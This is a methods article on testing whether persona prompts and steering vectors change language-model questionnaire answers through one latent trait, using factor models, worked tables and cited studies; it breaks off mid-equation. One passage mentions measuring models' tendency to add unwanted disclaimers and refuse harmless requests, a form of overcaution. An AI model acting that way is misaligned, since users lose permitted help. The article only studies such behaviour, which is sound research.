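# Testing whether manipulation effects on questionnaire items are mediated by one latent trait

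## The question and the measurement model behind it

A psychological questionnaire measures something that nobody can observe directly. To measure extraversion, psychologists write short statements such as "I am the life of the party", ask people to rate how well each one describes them, and average the ratings. Each statement is an item, and the items that go into one average form a scale. People who agree with one extraversion item tend to agree with the others. Psychologists explain this by an unobserved variable, the person's extraversion, that influences all the answers, and they call this kind of variable a latent trait, or factor.

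Experimenters also use scales to test whether they have changed a trait. They give some respondents a manipulation, such as a treatment or an instruction, and compare their scores with those of respondents who didn't receive it. If the scores are higher, the manipulation may have changed the trait, which then changed the responses to every item, or it may have affected the items separately. Psychometrics, the science of psychological testing, has methods for distinguishing these explanations. Researchers can also apply these methods to language models, whose questionnaire scores are very easy to change.

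Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave personality tests to 18 language models and then used lists of adjectives to push the scores of twelve of them up and down. To get moderately high extraversion, they told the language model to match a description that ended "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous." Qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely", and opposite adjectives at the low end, gave nine levels in all. The test was the IPIP-NEO, a 300-item personality inventory whose trait scores run from 1 to 5. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a median extraversion score of 1.02 under the lowest prompts and 4.90 under the highest. (These figures compare two opposite instructions, not an instruction with none.)

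A difference of 3.88 on a four-point range has to involve nearly every item, but we can't tell from the total score which of two explanations is right. The experimenters had matched their adjectives to the narrower sub-traits that the IPIP-NEO covers, with "talkative" for gregariousness, "bold" and "assertive" for assertiveness, and "active" for activity level. So the score could rise because the language model answers each item based on the closest adjective in the prompt. Or the adjectives could jointly put the model into a general outgoing state that determines all its answers.

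Some evidence comes from outside the questionnaire. Serapio-García and colleagues had four of the language models write social media posts under the same descriptions, then used software to rate personality from the text. These ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, as one would expect from a general state. But the prompts for the posts also contained the adjectives, and "talkative" can affect a post as directly as it affects a questionnaire answer.

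### The one-factor model

To separate the explanations, one needs an explicit account of how a trait produces answers. The usual one is the one-factor model, which descends from Charles Spearman's work on intelligence in 1904. In words, a respondent's answer to an item equals a baseline for that item, plus the respondent's trait level multiplied by the item's sensitivity to the trait, plus error. In symbols, for item i:

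xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢη + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the answer and η (eta) is the respondent's level on the latent trait. The intercept τᵢ is the item's expected answer when the trait is at zero. The loading λᵢ is how much the expected answer changes for each one-unit rise in the trait. The error εᵢ is everything else that affects this answer. It averages zero and is unrelated to the trait. In the simplest version, the errors on different items are also unrelated to each other.

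A latent trait has no natural unit, so the analyst has to pick one. A common choice is to set the variance of the trait to 1, which makes one unit equal to one standard deviation of the trait among the respondents. Many texts also shift every item to a mean of zero, which removes the intercept from the equation. Comparing a manipulated condition with a control condition requires the intercept, because the comparison is between item means.

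Although η is invisible, the model has consequences that data can contradict. If the errors are unrelated, two items can covary only because both depend on the trait, and with a trait variance of 1 their covariance must equal the product of their loadings:

Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = λᵢλⱼ

Two items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should have a covariance of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Five items form ten pairs, so five loadings have to reproduce ten covariances. When the predicted covariances are close to the observed ones, researchers conclude that the one-factor model fits, and they usually then treat the scale as a measure of one thing.

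On the usual reading of this model, the trait is a common cause of the answers. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) contrasts this with socioeconomic status, which researchers compute from income, education and neighbourhood. A pay rise changes a person's socioeconomic status but is not caused by it. Asking whether a manipulation "moved the trait" makes sense only if the trait causes the answers, as extraversion supposedly does.

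### Where the manipulation enters

A path diagram shows each variable as a node and each causal effect as an arrow. The one-factor model has an arrow from the trait to every item. Now add the manipulation as a variable T, equal to 1 for respondents who receive it and 0 for the rest. Its arrows can go to different places:

```
Through the trait:       T → η → x₁ … x₅
Straight to the items:   T → x₁ … x₅ ← η
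Mixed:                   T → η → x₁ … x₅   and   T → x₅
```

The top diagram shows full mediation, the hypothesis that the manipulation affects the items only through the latent trait. In the middle diagram, the trait still explains why some respondents agree with the items more than others do, but the manipulation does not affect it. Each arrow from T to an item is a direct effect, which can be any size, including zero for some items. In the mixed diagram, the manipulation changes the trait and also directly affects one or more items. A prompt full of trait adjectives seems likely to do this. It might induce a general outgoing state and, because it contains the word "talkative", have an additional effect on an item about talking.

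The average score can rise by the same amount under any of the three.

### Basic and structural factor models

In *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) argue that a well-fitting one-factor model is not enough to establish the top diagram. They distinguish between basic and structural factor models. In a *basic* factor model, only the equation above has to hold, so the model describes how the answers covary. A *structural* factor model adds a causal assumption that outside causes affect the items only through the trait, and that the items themselves have no effects on anything that comes later. Every other variable must then be independent of the items once the trait is held fixed. For example, two respondents with the same trait level should have the same expected answers even if only one of them received the manipulation.

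Good fit of the basic model cannot establish the structural one. Suppose a manipulation adds exactly one point to everybody's answer on item five and does nothing else. Within the manipulated group, this does not change how item five covaries with the other four items, so the one-factor model fits this group as well as it fits the control group, with the same loadings. Only the mean of item five changes, and a model of covariances does not use means.

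The problem can appear when a sample includes both treated and untreated people. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt describe a treatment that directly affects two items of a scale and gradually comes into wide use. If the treatment raises each item by one point, the items' loadings are 0.8 and 0.7, and half of a new sample has had the treatment, then the covariance of the two items rises by 0.25, from 0.56 to 0.81, while every other covariance stays the same. One factor no longer explains the covariances as it did before the treatment came into use, which could not happen under a structural model.

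VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's real example is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire with an excellent psychometric record. Kim and colleagues had followed about 13,000 Americans for four years and related their answers to mortality. For four of the items, greater satisfaction was associated with a lower risk of death, with risk ratios between 0.72 and 0.85. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", the ratio was 0.98, which is effectively no association. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt used a formal test to reject the structural model for this scale. The structural assumption applies to outcomes such as mortality as well as to manipulations. They do not consider the scale bad, and it can still be a sensible summary of several aspects of a life, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of one causal quantity.

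Such a rejection is possible because the structural model, unlike the basic one, requires the items' mean differences to be proportional to their loadings.

A single factor can also appear where there are two. VanderWeele's example in *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis* is anxiety and depression. Factor analyses of their items tend to suggest one factor, yet there is considerable evidence that anxiety leads to depression and depression to anxiety. Two traits that increase each other over time look like one in data from a single occasion. Borsboom and colleagues cite a more extreme demonstration, in which people tossed coins and the researcher scored the tosses as item responses. The results fit the Rasch model, a standard one-trait model for right-or-wrong items, perfectly, although presumably no coin-tossing trait produced them.

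Borsboom and colleagues also point out that differences between people need not reflect how each person would change. Einstein may outscore John on an intelligence test because he is more intelligent, but it does not follow that reducing some quantity inside Einstein would lower his score. The two kinds of claim agree for height, since Einstein in platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller man, but for psychological traits this agreement has to be shown. Factor models usually come from data on differences between respondents, whereas a manipulation changes the respondents themselves. Its effects may therefore lie on a different dimension from the one that separates unmanipulated respondents.

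### Language models as respondents

Giving a questionnaire to a language model means putting an item and its answer options into a prompt and recording which option the model selects. Serapio-García and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the options as continuations of the prompt and took the most probable one, rather than having the model write an answer. They put each item in a separate prompt, so no answer could influence another.

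A factor model also needs many respondents who differ, and one language model with one fixed prompt counts as only one. The usual remedy is to vary the text around the items. In their main validation study, Serapio-García and colleagues combined 50 short biographies (such as "I like to remodel homes"), five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the options. This produced 1,250 response profiles, and they used each one for all the items. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), a "generated respondent" is also an instruction and a persona description that stay fixed across 100 questions, but the prompt also includes up to three of the respondent's earlier answers. Researchers can instead count each language model as a respondent, but in *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) found that differences between 244 models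 accounted for only 3% of the variance in personality scores.

One of the two manipulations of particular interest is the persona prompt, an instruction that tells a language model to answer as a person of a given description. The description may be a list of adjectives, as above, a few demographic facts, or a name. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used the form "You are [character] from [franchise]" to collect questionnaire answers for 406 fictional characters. The templates in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) confine the persona to the instructions and leave the wording and order of the answer options unchanged. This is worth copying, because changing the options would alter the items as well as the respondent.

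A steering vector works inside the language model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A steering vector is a direction added to these activations to push the output towards some property. Frising and Balcells write the operation as

h ← h + αr

where h is the activation at some layer, r is the direction and α sets the strength. They found their directions by regressing the characters' trait scores on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. Then they asked the steered model to choose, from five outgoing and five withdrawn statements, the five that suited it best. Changing α shifted the choice between the two kinds, and beyond a strength of about 0.4 in either direction the output turned to gibberish.

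Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, so it adds no word such as "talkative" that might also appear in an item. That removes one route to direct effects, but the added direction could still affect some items more than expected from their loadings.

### A five-item example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a scale has five items with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on a latent trait with variance 1. Three manipulations of the same respondents produce the item shifts below. An item shift is the difference in an item's mean answer between the manipulated and control conditions, in the same units as the loadings.

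| Item | Loading | Shift, pattern A | Shift, pattern B | Shift, pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.41 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

Added up over the five items, the score rises by 3.01 in pattern A, 3.80 in pattern B and 3.00 in pattern C.

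## Choosing respondents, items and conditions

The five-item example took the loadings as known. In a real study the researcher has to estimate them, which requires respondents who differ on the trait. If all respondents were equally extraverted, extraversion could not make their answers to different items rise and fall together, and the covariances used to estimate the loadings would be zero. People already differ in extraversion, but with language models the researcher has to find or create these differences, and the loadings describe only the resulting population.

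### Repeated samples from one language model

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary. At a temperature of zero the model always picks the most probable word, and at higher temperatures it can answer the same item differently each time. So the easiest way to get a hundred respondents is to give one model the same questionnaire a hundred times.

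In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 the BFI-2 100 times at a temperature of 1. The BFI-2 is a 60-item test of the Big Five, the five broad traits that most personality questionnaires cover. Each prompt included the earlier items and GPT-4's answers to them. GPT-4 answered 18 of the items identically in every run, so the researchers had to drop those. For one remaining item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", they compared GPT-4's loading on open-mindedness, 0.25, with a published loading of 0.60 from 470 people. The square of a standardised loading is the share of the item's variance that the trait accounts for, which is about 6% for GPT-4 and 36% for the people.

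One item from a 2023 model is weak evidence. The researchers also used principal component analysis, which, unlike the factor model, doesn't separate the trait from the errors. However, they report that an earlier study, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), varied the respondents in other ways, by assigning personas or fixing a random first answer, and also found that the BFI-2 worked differently in humans and language models.

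I think the larger difficulty lies in what varies between runs.

If each item goes into a separate prompt, the random pick for one item is independent of the pick for the next, and the expected covariance is zero. Putting all the items into one conversation produces covariances, but they arise because the model reads its earlier answers, so the loadings describe how its early picks affect its later ones. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term pseudoreplication for treating repeated runs of one model as different participants. These runs can show how reliably the model answers, but they are repeated measurements of a single respondent.

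### Many language models

If each language model counts as one respondent, the loadings describe the population of existing models. Zierahn and colleagues first assessed five Big Five inventories for content validity, or whether the items are suitable for describing language models. Items adapted for language models could meet their standard, but the original human items did not. They then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Only 3% of the variance was between models, and four of the five traits collapsed into one, with correlations of 0.92 or higher.

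Both results make it hard to estimate loadings from such a sample. The 3% leaves little variation to estimate them from. Two traits that correlate at 0.92 share about 85% of their variance, so the loadings for one of the four traits would be almost the same as loadings on a general factor behind all four. A persona that changed one trait could then pass a test meant for another.

The general factor may not be a personality trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 models. They attributed 81–90% of the variation between models to a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content, compared with 9–16% of the variation among 20,993 people. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) also found that 50 models differed mainly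 along one dimension across 45 questionnaires.

Items about what language models do may work better. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 such items, on behaviors like adding unwanted disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The answers of 25 models gave five factors, with nearly the same loadings in each half of the data.

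The 25 models are not independent respondents, because models from one developer share training data and methods. Contreras collected 30 answers per item from each model and weighted them so that each model counted once. He also repeated the analysis, leaving out one developer's models each time. Most factors barely changed, but the verbosity factor depended heavily on OpenAI's four models. Without them, its similarity to the original factor fell to 0.61, on a coefficient where 0.95 or more means equivalent.

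These loadings also don't fit the question, because they describe how language models differ from each other, while a persona prompt or steering vector changes a single model. The two kinds of difference need not follow the same dimension, as Borsboom and colleagues' warning about Einstein and John explains.

### One language model with many backgrounds

A researcher can also keep one language model and vary the person it plays. Each background description then counts as a respondent, and the loadings describe the range of people the model simulates from these descriptions. This design suits the question best because the manipulation acts on the same model that supplied the loadings, and each description can appear in both the control and the manipulated condition.

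The items do correlate across such respondents, often more strongly than across people. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compared simulated and human survey answers and found that the median of the average correlation between items was 0.36 for language models that generate text and 0.25 for the matching 100 people. The answers can also vary much less. With GPT-5.4-mini, the items typically had a standard deviation only 0.28 times the human one, so their covariances, and their loadings in scale points, must be far smaller than in people. This difference is not a problem by itself, because full mediation predicts the ratios between item shifts, and these would be the same if every loading were a third as large as in people. It would matter if some loadings shrank more than others and the researcher used the human values.

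If the respondents' descriptions consist of extraversion adjectives of various strengths, the loadings will reflect how strongly those adjectives affect each item. A persona prompt made of the same adjectives will then shift the items in the same ratios, whether or not there is a general outgoing state. Sentences like "I like to remodel homes" have little to do with extraversion, so using only these may leave the respondents nearly alike on that trait. A reasonable compromise is to describe jobs, habits and past events that bear on the trait, without using the wording of either the questionnaire or the manipulation.

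Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, offer some evidence that the relevance of the information given to a model matters more than its length. They gave language models information about real people and compared the simulated Big Five answers with those people's own. Demographic facts alone worked poorly, but selected information that was highly relevant to the Big Five worked nearly as well as all the available information.

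A study can have far fewer independent respondents than profiles. Serapio-García and colleagues made their 1,250 profiles by combining each of 50 biographies with 25 formats, so for a claim about people with different backgrounds, the number of independent respondents is closer to 50. If each description also appears in both conditions, its two sets of answers form a pair. The tests of VanderWeele and Vansteelandt assume that respondents are independent, so treating each set of answers as a separate respondent would make the results look more certain than they are. One remedy is to bootstrap whole descriptions, where the analyst repeatedly draws descriptions at random with replacement, takes all the answers belonging to each one, and recalculates the loadings and shifts.

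### Loadings from human data

For an established questionnaire, the researcher could use published human loadings instead of estimating new ones. These come from large samples, and the manipulation cannot have influenced them, but they may not hold for respondents that aren't human.

Zhang and Ma tested whether the loadings carry over from people to language models, using a network-based method related to factor analysis and four models, including Gemma-4-31B-it and DeepSeek V4-Flash. In their main personality study, the loadings were not equal in any comparison between people and their simulated counterparts. Loadings differed significantly for more than half of the items and were often stronger in the language model. The differences recurred most in neuroticism and openness.

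A failed test is ambiguous when the loadings come from human data. If an item shifts more than its human loading predicts, the manipulation may affect it directly, or the item may depend more on the trait in this language model than it does in people. The model may also have seen the questionnaire in training. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models and found strong contamination for popular inventories, including the 44-item Big Five Inventory. A model that has learned which items belong together could use that knowledge to reproduce a human-like pattern. New or reworded items reduce this risk, but they have no published human loadings.

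Human loadings are still useful for testing how realistic the simulation is, by checking whether a persona changes the items in the same ratios in which extraverted and introverted people differ on them.

### Why the loadings must come from within conditions

Suppose a researcher has 500 descriptions and has collected answers to every item with and without a persona prompt. Putting all 1,000 rows into one factor analysis can hide the effects the researcher is looking for, even though more data should give more precise loadings.

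Write Δᵢ for the shift of item i. With two conditions of equal size, the overall mean of item i lies halfway between the two condition means. The control mean is Δᵢ/2 below it and the manipulated mean is Δᵢ/2 above it, and the same holds for item j. Covariance is the average product of two items' deviations from their means. The condition means contribute (−Δᵢ/2)(−Δⱼ/2) in the control condition and (Δᵢ/2)(Δⱼ/2) in the manipulated one, which is ΔᵢΔⱼ/4 both times. If the covariance within each condition is λᵢλⱼ, the pooled covariance is

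Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = λᵢλⱼ + ΔᵢΔⱼ/4

Pooling therefore adds one quarter of the product of the two shifts to the items' covariance, which is why the treatment that raised two items by one point each also raised their covariance by 0.25.

In pattern B, items one and five have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4, so their covariance within a condition is 0.32. Their shifts are 0.82 and 1.20, and pooling the conditions adds a quarter of the product of these shifts, or 0.246. The pooled covariance is therefore 0.566, over three quarters higher than the covariance within a condition. A factor analysis of all five items accounts for this increase mostly by raising the loading of item five from 0.40 to about 0.63.

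Under full mediation, the ratio of shift to loading should be the same for every item. The table shows how pooling the conditions affects this comparison, first for pattern B and then for a persona that shifts every item three times as far.

| Source of loadings | Loading, item 1 | Loading, item 5 | Shift ÷ loading, item 1 | Shift ÷ loading, item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within conditions | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.03 | 3.00 |
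| Pooled | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1.92 |
| Pooled, shifts three times as large | 1.47 | 1.72 | 1.68 | 2.09 |

With the correct loadings, item five shifts almost three times as much as it should relative to item one. With pooled loadings, it appears to shift only about twice as much as it should, and with the stronger persona only 1.25 times. As the shifts grow, the term ΔᵢΔⱼ/4 becomes much larger than λᵢλⱼ, and each pooled loading approaches half of its item's shift, so the ratio of shift to loading approaches 2 for every item. The pooled loadings then reflect the persona's effects, and the test passes whether or not one latent trait mediates them.

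In this example, the fit of the factor model does not reveal the problem, because only item five departs from the pattern of the others and a one-factor model can fit one deviating item by changing its loading.

Pooling is harmless when full mediation is true. Each item's shift then equals its loading times δ, the shift in the trait, and the pooled covariance of items i and j becomes λᵢλⱼ(1 + δ²/4). All loadings grow by the same factor, so their ratios don't change. This is why VanderWeele and Vansteelandt can estimate loadings from all subjects together without rejecting true structural models too often. Pooling weakens the test when the structural model is false, but only slightly if the group differences are small. For example, if two items each shift by 0.2, pooling raises their covariance by only 0.01.

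Persona prompts can have far larger effects. GPT-4o's extraversion scores differed by 3.88 points between the lowest and highest prompts. If two items each moved by that much, their covariance would rise by 3.76. The maximum covariance for two items on a five-point scale is 4.

The analyst can fix this by subtracting each condition's item means from the answers in that condition before computing covariances, or by estimating the loadings from the control condition alone. Using the control condition alone is safer when the persona is strong, because a strong persona may override the background descriptions and push answers to the end of the scale. The analyst can use the data to test the separate hypothesis that the loadings are equal in the two conditions.

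The control condition should keep the same description, item and answer format, and leave out only the manipulation. A comparison of two opposite personas, as in the GPT-4o figures, has no condition in which the backgrounds can vary freely. Planning several different manipulations also helps, since the effects of a single one may match the loadings by chance.

### Choosing items

The items should have clearly different loadings. If all five loadings were 0.6, full mediation would predict five equal shifts. Pattern C, where every item rises by 0.60, would then fit full mediation perfectly, even if something other than the trait had raised all the answers equally. With loadings from 0.8 down to 0.4, pattern C does not fit, because the shift divided by the loading is 0.75 for item one and 1.5 for item five. Questionnaire developers tend to keep the items with the highest loadings, so a researcher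 may have to add some with lower loadings.

A scale also needs reverse-keyed items, such as "I keep my cool" for neuroticism, which a person high on the trait should reject. This item has a negative loading, so under full mediation, a manipulation that raises neuroticism should lower agreement with it. A general push towards "agree" would raise agreement instead.

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 language models on 29 scales and behavioural tasks with different proportions of reverse-keyed items. On those with few or none, the average correlation between items across the models was 0.61, which most researchers would take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced ones, it was about zero. A factor from a scale without reverse-keyed items could therefore be little more than a habit of agreeing or disagreeing. The models answered in their default state, so the study didn't measure how much trait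 variation background descriptions can create.

### Collecting the answers

If all the items are asked in one conversation instead of in separate prompts, a persona might directly affect only the first answer, and the language model might then make its later answers consistent with it. All the items would shift, as they would if the persona had changed a latent trait. This consistency would also distort the covariances between items by correlating their errors, which the usual way of estimating loadings assumes are unrelated.

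One argument for asking all the items in a single conversation is that people also fill in a questionnaire in one sitting and can remember their earlier answers. But the order of the items can then affect the answers. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave questionnaires to more than two dozen language models in 250 random item orders, with the earlier answers visible and the temperature at zero. Even models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Seeing the conversation history made answers more consistent in models above about 50 billion parameters and much less consistent in smaller ones.

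A variation of 0.3 is close to the smaller shifts in pattern A, so a single fixed order could distort the ratios between items. Averaging over 250 random orders reduces the standard error to about 0.02 (0.3 divided by the square root of 250).

The researcher also has to decide what to record as the answer. For example, a language model might give probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to the options 3, 4 and 5, and a manipulation might change them to 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5. The expected value, the sum of each option multiplied by its probability, rises from 4.30 to 4.45, while the most probable option changes from 4 to 5. Recording only the most probable option would therefore exaggerate this shift, and on another item it could hide a shift completely.

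Expected values are better when the developer provides the answer probabilities. Otherwise, the researcher can sample several answers and average them. Contreras compared the two methods in the seven models that allowed it, and the averages over 30 samples correlated with the expected values at 0.999. A single sampled answer is noisier, but if each item has its own prompt, the noise is unrelated across items. This noise lowers the correlations between items but doesn't change the expected covariances, so it doesn't change the unstandardised loadings either.

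Sampling may be the only practical method for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the probability of each answer depends on that reasoning. Tosato and colleagues found that reasoning generally increased the variation between runs, so these models may need more samples.

### Wording as part of the design

Prompts that mean the same thing can produce different answers. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured this in 13 small open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters in *The Unsampled Truth*. They combined five personas with five equivalent versions each of the persona text, the task instruction, the item and the symbols for the answer options. On the Big Five Inventory, switching between two equivalent prompts moved the distribution of answers by 0.5 to 1.05 points on average, depending on the model. The instruction and the option symbols, such as "1–5"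 or "A–E", usually mattered more than rewording the persona or the item. Even in the 14-billion-parameter models, these changes in form explained more of the variation on some items than the choice of persona did.

The five personas may not have differed much in the traits that the questionnaires measure, which would make the wording look more important. Larger and newer models can also give steadier answers. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compared two prompts with the same meaning and found relatively small changes in the answers of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, but larger changes in other models. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), switching simulated respondents between Lithuanian and English changed their answers by 0.26 points per item on average. But Tosato and colleagues found that paraphrasing the items increased variability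 significantly in models of 50 billion parameters or more, so a researcher can't assume that paraphrasing won't affect a large model's answers.

Researchers can treat wording as a factor in the experiment by prompting the model with every combination of description, item and wording, both with and without the manipulation. If a wording raises answers equally in both conditions, its effect cancels out of the item shift, which is the difference between them. If the shift changes with the wording, the researchers can measure by how much. With 100 descriptions, two conditions, five wordings and ten items, this takes 10,000 prompts.

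Wording can distort the loadings in the same way as pooling the conditions. Suppose half of the profiles use letters for the answer options, and letters make the language model agree more with everything. Those profiles will then score higher on all items, which adds covariance unrelated to the trait. Subtracting the item means separately for each wording and condition removes this covariance and leaves the variation between descriptions.

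### An objection to factor models for simulated respondents

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, argue against using factor models on simulated respondents because even human groups often fail these tests. They cite cross-national research in which the fit for extraversion and openness generally fell below the usual standard, and a Big Five questionnaire whose thresholds differed between cultures. In their view, a language model would have to resemble people more closely than human populations resemble each other to pass, so it will almost certainly fail, and the failure does not show whether language models are improving. They therefore call it "both trivial and irrelevant" to read factor loadings or measurement invariance as signs of a language model's capability. They prefer to compare how average trait scores change with age in simulated and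 real populations.

This criticism is reasonable for studies that use invariance to grade realism. The mediation test instead compares a language model under a manipulation with the same model without it. Invariance isn't almost certain to fail in this comparison, since a manipulation that did nothing would leave loadings and intercepts exactly equal. The item-level results also matter, because they are needed to tell whether one trait mediated all the item shifts. Average scores by age can't show this, just as the total score couldn't distinguish the three patterns in the example.

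The objection still applies in part. It counts against using loadings borrowed from human data, because that means comparing simulated respondents with people again. Its concern about oversensitive tests also holds, because simulated respondents are easy to generate in large numbers, and with a large enough sample a test will reject full mediation over a deviation too small to matter. Researchers should therefore report how far each item departs from its predicted shift, along with the significance test.

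Bai and colleagues' concern about poor simulations is also a reason to check, before the manipulation, that the items share a stable common factor across background descriptions in the control condition. If they don't, there are no meaningful loadings to compare the shifts with, and a failed proportionality test would not be informative about the manipulation.

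## Testing whether items shift in proportion to their loadings

A researcher can test full mediation by checking whether the items' shifts are proportional to their loadings. If the manipulation affects the items only through the trait, an item with twice the loading of another should shift twice as far. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt prove this as their first theorem and base two statistical tests on it.

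### The proportionality theorem

Under full mediation, the manipulation changes neither an item's intercept nor its loading, and the errors average zero in both conditions. Averaging the one-factor equation over the respondents in each condition gives

E(xᵢ | T = 0) = τᵢ + λᵢE(η | T = 0)

E(xᵢ | T = 1) = τᵢ + λᵢE(η | T = 1)

where E(xᵢ | T = 1) is the expected answer to item i among respondents who received the manipulation. Subtracting the control line from the manipulated line removes the intercept and leaves

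Δᵢ = λᵢδ

where Δᵢ is again the item shift and δ the shift in the average trait level. For any other item j, Δⱼ = λⱼδ. Multiplying the equation for item i by λⱼ and the equation for item j by λᵢ makes both right-hand sides equal to λᵢλⱼδ, so

λⱼΔᵢ = λᵢΔⱼ

This is Theorem 1. If neither loading is zero, dividing both sides by λᵢλⱼ gives Δᵢ/λᵢ = Δⱼ/λⱼ. Each item's shift divided by its loading equals δ, the shift in the unobserved trait.

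The proof uses only averages, so the errors on different items may correlate and need not be normally distributed, and respondents may react to the manipulation by different amounts. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt add that the items may affect one another, provided the one-factor equation still holds. The assumption most likely to cause problems is that answers rise linearly with the trait, which they can't keep doing once many respondents have reached the top of a five-point scale.

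For the five-item example, the ratios of shift to loading are as follows.

| Item | Loading | Ratio, pattern A | Ratio, pattern B | Ratio, pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.03 | 3.00 | 1.50 |

All five ratios in pattern A are close to 1, which fits a trait that rose by about one standard deviation. Four of the items in pattern B fit the same shift, but item five would require a shift of three standard deviations.

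Pattern C, in which every item rises by 0.60, also fails the test. A trait shift that raises item one by 0.60 should raise item five, which has half the loading, by only 0.30. When the loadings differ, an equal shift on every item is therefore evidence against full mediation.

### The loading-based test

In real data the ratios are never exactly equal, because both the shifts and the loadings come from samples. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's main test measures whether the ratios differ by more than sampling error would explain. It has four steps:

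1. Estimate the loadings. The researcher looks for the loadings whose products λᵢλⱼ best match the covariances between different items, and leaves out each item's own variance because that includes error. This takes at least three items. For a manipulation with large effects, the covariances should come from within conditions.

2. Write down the means that full mediation allows. The mean of item i in condition z must equal γᵢ + (λᵢ/λ₁)β_z, where γᵢ is the item's mean in the control condition and β_z is the shift of item one in condition z. Once item one has its shift, the loadings fix the shifts of all the others.

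3. Find the values of γᵢ and β_z that bring these predicted means as close as possible to the observed ones. The measure of distance gives more weight to precise means, and it also allows for the correlations between items and for the uncertainty in the estimated loadings.

4. Compare the remaining distance with a χ² (chi-squared) distribution with (d−1)(p−1) degrees of freedom, where d is the number of items and p is the number of conditions. In large samples the distance follows this distribution if full mediation is true, so an unusually large value counts against it.

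The degrees of freedom are the number of ways the shifts could contradict full mediation. With d items and p conditions, one of them the control, there are d(p−1) item shifts. Full mediation leaves only p−1 free parameters, one trait shift per manipulated condition. The difference is (d−1)(p−1), or 4 for five items and two conditions.

To see how large a sample this takes, suppose that the loadings are known exactly, that every item has a variance of 1 within each condition, and that different respondents take part in the two conditions. The test statistic for the observed shifts in the example would then be:

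| Respondents per condition | Pattern A | Pattern B | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 7.3 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 180.1 | 36.4 |

With 4 degrees of freedom, a statistic above 9.49 is significant at the 5% level. With 100 respondents per condition, pattern B easily fails the test, but pattern C passes with a p-value of 0.12, so a researcher could not reject full mediation for a manipulation that adds 0.60 to every item. With 500 respondents, the same shifts clearly fail. If the same background descriptions appear in both conditions, the researcher should instead get the p-value by bootstrapping whole descriptions.

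A large statistic doesn't show which item is responsible. In pattern B, the best-fitting trait shift is 1.11, which lies between the shift that would fit item five and the shift that would fit the other four. Compared with what a shift of 1.11 predicts, item five rises by 0.76 too much, and the other four appear to rise by 0.05 to 0.08 too little, even though they do shift in proportion to their loadings. Estimating the direct effect on a particular item requires a MIMIC model.

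The loading-based test also has a weakness that the theorem doesn't share. Estimating loadings from covariances assumes that the errors on different items are unrelated, and two items with nearly the same wording can easily break this assumption. Suppose three items all have a true loading of 0.6, so each pair should have a covariance of 0.36, but similar wording raises the covariance of items one and two to 0.50. The estimated loadings become 0.71, 0.71 and 0.51. If the trait then rises by one unit and raises every item by 0.6, the ratios of shift to estimated loading are 0.85, 0.85 and 1.18. Because these ratios are unequal, a researcher with a large enough sample would reject full mediation even though it is true.

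### The loading-free test

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt designed their other test to avoid this problem. It doesn't use loadings, so two items are enough, but it requires at least three conditions.

The idea is that under full mediation every manipulation must produce the same profile of item shifts, apart from its overall size. If a manipulation in condition z moves the trait by some amount, item i shifts by

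Δᵢ(z) = αᵢβ_z

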